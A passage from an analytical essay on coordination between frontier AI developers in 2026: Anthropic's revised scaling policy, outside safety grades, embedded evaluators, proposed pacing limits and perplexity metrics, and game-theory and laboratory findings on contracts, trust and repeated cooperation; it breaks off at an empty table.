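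Anthropic weakened smaller parts of its policy first. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the promised detailed definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, though not the warning-sign tests the first version had mentioned.

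The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

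The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to behave badly, without pointing to any particular rival that had.

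Three commitments in an appendix replace part of the old promise. In them, a "highly capable" model is one that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
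| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make the same argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

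The table leaves out the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are each a month away from a highly capable model, and only xAI has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it isn't in the lead and one of its competitors isn't careful. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

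These clauses also make private information more valuable. Anthropic can't know that a rival's safeguards are strong unless the rival shows it, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. A developer that wants Anthropic to be careful now has a reason to document its own precautions, which may be the best feature of the new policy.

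Anthropic can also point to some success with the earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. The new version added regular risk reports and, for some models, outside review. But the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He may be right about the policy, but a rival trying to predict what Anthropic will do in two years must then consider that Anthropic might drop even an explicit promise if it decides the promise was unwise.

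### How outside graders saw it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, regularly compares companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, researchers collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June and organised them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each area from A to F, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

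| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Preparation for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledges depend on what competitors did.

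The grades rest partly on the experts' judgement, and the institute kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy.

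The information-sharing grade is less useful here than its name suggests, because it has no indicator for whether a company warns its rivals. It covers practices such as publishing the instructions given to a model, notifying governments of incidents and signing international pledges. A company could earn a B+ without ever telling a competitor about a jailbreak.

The institute also examined a newer, conditional kind of promise. Shortly before the Index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped simultaneously on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In the Tech Trenches essay *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer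 recalls describing Anthropic's version in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. That prediction is plausible, but a conditional offer can still be useful if a government can learn from it which terms the companies would accept.

### From the employees' letter to the September essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had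 endorsed it.

The signatories worked for companies that were competing for the same customers, so their letter was a kind of cooperation. It required little of those companies, because the signatories asked the government to act and did not commit their employers to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had begun to say that companies might have to pace AI development while society adapted.

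The pause in training after the Hugging Face incident did not stop OpenAI from releasing its next product, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and promoting it as a generational leap. At about the same time, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The release didn't contradict this warning, which was about future training, but it shows why outsiders found such warnings hard to interpret.

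Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Amodei gave a second reason for slowing down, which was that AI had begun to speed up its own development and might outrun anyone's ability to control it. The extra time would go into safety work. If a slowdown gained even a year or two before models reached critical abilities, Amodei argued, developers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The essay proposed three steps:

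- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors with access close to that of an employee check whether each frontier developer keeps its safety commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as anyone can verify them.

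Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also wanted the companies to start setting standards together, because laws take time, and expected this to work better with evaluators in place.

The same-day endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis are weak evidence of trust between the companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considered Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else, and a company that is behind would obviously benefit if the leaders slowed down. Altman's further promise, that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, was more substantial because it required OpenAI to give something up and people could check whether OpenAI kept it.

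It also fits a theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as the example. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. On this account, competition for staff can strengthen safety even though competition for customers weakens it. The evidence is Amodei's own, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to please a future employer. Still, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within hours, without a contract requiring it to.

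The governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto.

### Talks continued, and so did releases

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, which is what Amodei wanted to slow down.

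None of these releases broke an agreement. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time for safety work, not as stopping training, and the companies had set no common limit that a release could exceed. Some of the models were probably far along in development before September. But a rival would have found no proof in the product announcements that the others had slowed down.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve safety and security. It disclosed the pause on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI made the decision by itself, so it could also resume the work without other developers' agreement.

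Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept talking about AI risks and planning a joint standards body. Talking commits them to little and gives each some idea of what the others intend, which helps explain why the talks continued through a period of rapid releases. Cooperation will be harder to sustain if the body sets a standard that would delay one company's model but not another's.

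### Evaluators as a substitute for trust

Embedded evaluators are attractive because rivals don't have to take a company's word. If OpenAI doubts that Anthropic is keeping a promise, it can read what an independent team found inside Anthropic. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners at the largest banks. But those examiners work for the state, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

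Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that several evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. An evaluator that earns money from a company's success has less reason to report a serious failure.

The research non-profit METR was a more independent choice. Before Anthropic announced the details on 15 October, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic then became more flexible. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that, except on a few excluded subjects,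 Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers, chosen to suit the assessment |
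| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Nothing learned from conversations with staff may appear unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
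| Reply to redactions | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Zvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement falls short of Altman's 12 September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention that promise. Both companies delivered something valuable, and Anthropic delivered more of what it had promised. But most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

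In its work at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR said that the public version left out some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. A rival would have wanted to read the same passages for commercial reasons, so the need for secrecy really does conflict with verification.

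Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. That threshold is part of the policy's definition of a highly capable model, which determines when Anthropic's promises about competitors apply. The estimate is uncertain enough that Anthropic could disagree, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to a member of Anthropic's staff. An evaluator can tell the public and rivals that a company may have reached the point where a promise takes effect, but it can't make the company act on the promise.

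### Two plans on one day

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. No safety incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had put off the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better. It also barred each new model that advances the frontier from use in capabilities research for 14 days after training.

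Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see the day training begins. It added that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares began trading, and that its latest products had come out on schedule. The essay concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move a date. Outsiders still can't verify the dates, but a fully embedded evaluator could confirm them.

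Amodei did not present the delay as a model of how the industry should govern itself. He wrote, in a line quoted by Zvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Although his company had relied for years on voluntary policies and the example they set, his essay calls for legally enforceable standards that cover every frontier developer, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Regulators would also have the power to stop dangerous training.

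A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Their reason resembles Anthropic's in February. OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and a company that is more careful than its rivals falls behind. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that the law decides in Amodei's plan, while an agreement between laboratories decides in OpenAI's. OpenAI didn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

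Amodei's plan revived the complaint that regulation would protect established companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control the rules. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, agreed and added that Amodei had given little thought to who would control the regulator.

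### A public argument about how to measure

OpenAI's shared limits need a measure that every company accepts. On 22 November, Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability for each next token, a word or part of a word. The average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next is the log-perplexity:

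*L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the preceding text)*

N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models as if they were choosing among about 2.2.

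According to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to exceed an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models to a specified standard. He did not specify an initial limit or a date.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material, so Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores aren't directly comparable. It also covers only the first stage of training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI had made most of that progress in later stages of training.

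Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December with a similar criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and added that companies could easily game the measure. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, because they could improve a model that way without approaching the limit. Four days earlier, Amodei had welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one.

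Kaplan also published Anthropic's own perplexity figures within two weeks of OpenAI's release and offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure. OpenAI had called its figures competitively sensitive when it released them, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. No known agreement required either company to publish. The exchange looks like the beginning of a relational contract, in which one company discloses information because the other has, though public pressure may have contributed.

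## What game theory predicts about contracts and repeated dealing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain when a company gains by returning a favour, as Anthropic did when it gave its own perplexity figures in return for OpenAI's. It also predicts that a signed agreement can strengthen or undermine this kind of cooperation.

### When cooperation pays

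Suppose developers A and B keep finding flaws that affect each other's models. Every three months, each decides whether to warn the other or to cheat by keeping quiet. If both warn, each gets a payoff of R, and if both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets S. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, for example if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

If the companies dealt with each other only once, each would do better by cheating, whether the other cooperated (5 instead of 3) or cheated (1 instead of 0). Both would therefore cheat and end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

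If they deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Let d be the weight that a company gives to the next period compared with this one. A company might have a d of 0.8 because it sees a one-in-five chance that the relationship will be over in three months. Suppose also that one breach ends cooperation for good, which game theorists call a trigger strategy. A company that always cooperates gets R in every period:

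*R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)*

A company that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, or *T + dP/(1 − d)*. Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

*d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the next period must count at least half as much as this one. If A could gain more by getting ahead, so that T = 9, the threshold would rise to 6/8 = 0.75.

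The companies also need to notice cheating. If B takes k periods to discover that A has cheated, A collects T k times before it loses anything, and cooperation holds only if *d* to the power *k* reaches the same ratio. With the original payoffs and a delay of four periods, the threshold is the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. In this example, a year's delay therefore undermines cooperation more than the larger prize does, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

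Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, so the thresholds are useful only for comparing situations.

### What a contract changes

A contract can make cheating less attractive. Suppose a company that cheats has a 10% chance of having to pay 10, an expected penalty of 1. With the larger prize, this lowers T from 9 to 8 and the threshold from 0.75 to 5/7, or about 0.71.

But a contract can also make a breakdown less damaging. Suppose A and B sign an agreement that guarantees basic warnings even after they fall out, so that P rises from 1 to 2. With the original prize, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, because a company has less to lose by cheating.

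| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest d that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Larger prize | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cheating unseen for four periods | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Larger prize, penalty of 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Better fallback | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Larger prize, penalty of 1 and better fallback | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the contract does both, and it makes cooperation harder than it would be without one. The penalty would have to be 3 to offset the better fallback.

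The contract's better fallback can hurt companies that value the future enough to cooperate without it, and help companies that don't. If d, the weight they give to future payoffs, is 0.6, A and B could cooperate without the contract and get 3 each, but with it their cooperation may collapse and leave them with 2 each. If d is 0.4, they could not have cooperated anyway, and the contract raises their payoffs from 1 to 2.

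Even if d is high enough, A has no reason to cooperate if it expects B to cheat every time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) therefore treats trust as the probability p that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. Suppose that d is 0.6 and that B will either cheat every time or cooperate until A cheats. If B cooperates, A gets 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by always cheating. If B always cheats, A gets 1.5 by cooperating until it discovers the cheating, and 2.5 by always cheating. A should therefore cooperate only if p is above one half. If d is 0.8, p only needs to be above one seventh.

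A contract can replace some of this trust. Suppose d is still 0.6 and a company that cheats alone must pay the other damages of 1. A then loses nothing by trying to cooperate with a cheat, so any p above zero is enough. If the same sum went to a regulator, p would have to exceed one third. Damages are therefore more useful than fines for starting a relationship between companies that barely trust each other, at least if the injured company can collect them.

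### Formal and relational contracts

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found the problem with better fallbacks while studying how firms pay workers. Their inspiration was Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer of welding equipment that paid workers for each piece they made and added a bonus for qualities such as dependability and cooperation. A court could enforce the piece rate but not the bonus, so workers had to rely on the firm to keep its promise. The firm has a reason to keep it if

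*B ≤ (1/r) × (V − F)*

B is the bonus, r is the interest rate per period, V is the value the relationship creates each period, and F is the value of the better alternative after a breakdown, either a formal contract alone or no dealings at all. The developers' condition has the same form. If *d = 1/(1 + r)*, it becomes *T − R ≤ (1/r) × (R − P)*, so the gain from cheating now must not exceed the present value of the cooperation lost later.

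In a later essay, *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) recall that they expected only one of their main results, that formal and informal incentives can replace each other. They also found that improving a formal contract that is too poor to use alone can make informal promises more credible, because the relationship becomes more valuable while the parties' fallback if it breaks down stays the same. But a formal contract that works tolerably well alone can make every informal promise too tempting to break, including promises that would have worked better than the contract.

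A confidentiality clause probably helps AI developers cooperate. It is worth little alone, because it protects only what a rival chooses to share, but it makes sharing safer. A law requiring developers to report flaws to a common database would give them much more to fall back on if they stopped cooperating voluntarily. Because they would then lose less by falling out, they might volunteer less beyond the legal minimum. The law could still be worthwhile, because it would also bring warnings to companies that had never trusted each other.

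The harmful result depends on the assumption that the parties adopt the best available formal contract after a breakdown. Angry rivals might refuse to sign anything, which would make the fallback worse and cheating less tempting. The companies could also write an agreement that penalizes a serious breach and then ends, so that it doesn't improve the fallback. This would work only if they didn't promptly sign a replacement.

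Companies also rely on relationships because their contracts are incomplete, leaving out situations that later matter. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain that a formal contract has to describe duties in advance, in terms a court can check afterwards. A relational contract can depend on things that only the parties can observe, or that would have been impractical to specify beforehand. They mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which the two sides filled informally. Developers trying to agree on how to handle a dangerous capability would face a harder task, since some of the capabilities they worry about don't exist yet.

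A contract can avoid part of this difficulty by settling who decides instead of what they must decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) consulted practitioners for *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*. The practitioners' main concerns included how an alliance affected each partner's other business and how to adapt to events that the contract hadn't foreseen. Judy Lewent, then Merck's chief financial officer, told the researchers that in its best deals the company would "put the contract in a drawer and build a relationship on top".

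Even when companies rely on an informal understanding, their signed contract matters because it determines who can abuse a decision. Suppose that A and B must judge whether a flaw is serious enough to justify a pause, and that their future cooperation is worth 4 to them. A could gain up to 6 by deciding selfishly, whereas B could gain only 2. Their understanding will therefore survive if the contract gives the decision to B, but not if it gives it to A. In general, Gibbons and colleagues recommend allocating control to minimise the greatest combined temptation to break the understanding. A neutral body might be less tempted than either company, though the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would depend on its founders.

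### When cheating is hard to see

Suppose A's warnings become rarer. A may be hiding flaws, or it may have found fewer, and B can't tell which. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel, whose members restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price could mean that a firm has overproduced or that customers are buying less.

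In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price. They still carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped. An observer who saw a price war might therefore wrongly conclude that the agreement had failed.

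The same problem can make cooperation between developers harder to sustain. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and one bad sign ends cooperation for good. The sign appears in one period in ten when both companies are honest, and in half of the periods when one cheats. The threshold for d then rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1), or about 0.77. Even if both companies are always honest, cooperation will end after ten periods on average.

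A temporary punishment avoids a permanent break over a false alarm. If B can identify cheating reliably and suspends cooperation for two periods, it deters A as long as *d + d²* is at least 1. This requires a d of about 0.62, only slightly more than permanent punishment requires. With the larger prize, however, a suspension of three periods or fewer can't deter A, because A gains 6 by cheating and loses at most 2 in each suspended period. Askell and colleagues also see value in some forgiveness, so that a mistake doesn't start a lasting cycle of distrust.

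A written agreement can help even if no court will enforce it. Suppose A and B agree on a deadline for warnings and on a log of when they discovered each flaw. If this eliminates false alarms and reveals cheating in 90% of cases, the threshold falls from 0.77 to about 0.53.

The same theory applies to running a cartel. Records that let developers check each other's safety work could also help them check each other's output, so antitrust lawyers would have reason to examine those records.

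### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only one round. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

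If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(e × n)*, up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the probability to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

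Teams become more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams (μ = 1), this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But repeated cooperation requires information about whether a rival has kept its word. Ideally, developers would learn about each other's conduct without learning who is ahead, but a report on a dangerous capability, which the FMF agreement allows, can reveal both.

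*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model of a race between AI developers. Pairs of developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A developer that ignores safety works 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy others who have done better instead of calculating their best move. If the risk of disaster from ignoring safety is between about 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were careful, but copying makes most of them careless.

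Before racing, two developers may promise each other to be safe. If one breaks the promise, the other or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. In the lower part of the dangerous range, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it with others who have made it, punish those who break it, and take risks against anyone who refuses to make it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditional safety policies resemble this strategy, but without the punishment.

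The promises work best when punishment hurts the cheat much more than the punisher. When it hurts both equally, some developers sign and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggest punishing cheats through legal contracts or damage to their reputations. In their model, a developer loses only its own winnings in a disaster, so they count carelessness as better for developers as a group when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Most people who could be harmed would object to a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the model included harm to outsiders, it would give much less support to letting developers opt out.

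*Media and responsible AI governance*, a 2025 paper on developers, regulators, users and the media, gives users a role in enforcement. It cites an earlier finding that safe development requires users to base their trust in developers on whether regulators are effective.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why companies might race even if they expect racing to leave them worse off. Suppose an AI is worth 10 if it is safe, of which the leader gets 80% and the follower 20%. It has a 50% chance of being safe, and otherwise a disaster costs each company 10. Leading costs 1. The leader expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −2, and the follower expects 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. Both would prefer no race, but if there is one, each would rather lead. The possible disaster doesn't affect that preference because it costs a company the same whether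 it leads or follows.

In that model, direct cooperation isn't worthwhile for developers once they include the cost of finding a partner. Cooperation can also speed up both companies' work, which increases the expected damage unless an intermediary charges them for it. The paper calls cooperation between developers rare, which undervalues the FMF's exchanges and the companies' recent talks. But its warning about acceleration is reasonable, since a technique that makes models safer may also make them more useful.

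*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines a model with an experiment and attributes unsafe choices largely to rivals' behaviour and the fear of falling behind.

A race may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing between countries, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, but argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe even for the winner and may not bring lasting dominance. If this makes the payoff for racing against a careful rival (T) smaller than the payoff when both are careful (R), a company that expects its rival to be careful wants to be careful too. This is a stag hunt, in which the companies need reassurance more than punishment.

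*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in such situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It treats standard-setting as a coordination game, in which the parties mainly need to make the same choice. In the simplest coordination games, a written agreement with no penalty can be enough to get them to do so. For example, if every developer wants a common format for incident reports, none gains by using a different one once they have agreed.

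### Where the models fail

Most of these models have either two players or a large population, but there are about five or six frontier developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its assumption of two identical players may not fit a race that includes private companies. With only two developers, each knows whom to punish. In a group of six, a developer that responds to one member's silence by sending fewer warnings to everyone also harms four innocent members. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, developers can single out a cheat and exclude it, and written membership rules would make this easier. But if they excluded a leading developer, the others would lose its warnings.

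The stakes are also changing, whereas Green and Porter assume a stable industry. With the original R and P and d = 0.6, cooperation can last only if T is at most 6. If AI that automates research makes a lead more valuable, T could rise above 6 even though neither company has become less trustworthy. If A expects this to happen next year, it already has less reason to cooperate today.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both companies know which round is the last. Cheating in that round puts no future cooperation at risk, so both cheat. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can survive if neither company knows when the end will come, as long as it is unlikely to be soon. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round, because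 the winner might no longer need its rivals.

In a last round, a contract would have to deter defection by itself, so the expected penalty would need to be at least T − R, which is 2 with the original payoffs and 6 with the larger prize. A court might not be able to collect the penalty from a company that had become extremely powerful.

Finally, the models treat each company as a single decision-maker, but companies consist of many people. Askell and colleagues note that many employees care about more than profit, and that a company may cheat without intending to. OpenAI's missed warning in May 2026 would count as unintentional cheating. Engineers who change employers may bring knowledge of how their old company treats its promises, which makes cheating harder to hide. But a manager who gave a rival an unwritten assurance may also leave, and the next manager may not know about it.

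A reputation can sometimes survive such changes. In the working-paper version of the article on pay, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) point out that the single worker in their model could be replaced by a series of workers who each stay for one period, as long as every newcomer learns what happened before. A new head of security at B could read a shared log of past warnings to learn how A had behaved.

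## What laboratory experiments found about contracts and trust

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would gain by keeping a flaw from its rivals, but in a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs themselves and pay people accordingly. They can also give a contract to only some participants, chosen at random, which makes it much easier to tell what the contract changed. The participants are mostly students playing for small sums, so the results are a better guide to how contracts and trust affect each other than to how large the effect is between companies.

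### Repetition and experience

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants. In most of these experiments, the same two people play repeated rounds, and a random draw after each round determines whether they play another. The probability of another round corresponds to *d*, the weight on the next period in the theory. When a game ends, the participants play further games under the same rules.

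The table gives estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. The estimates assume that the gain from cheating a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with someone who cheats each equal half the benefit of mutual cooperation.

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
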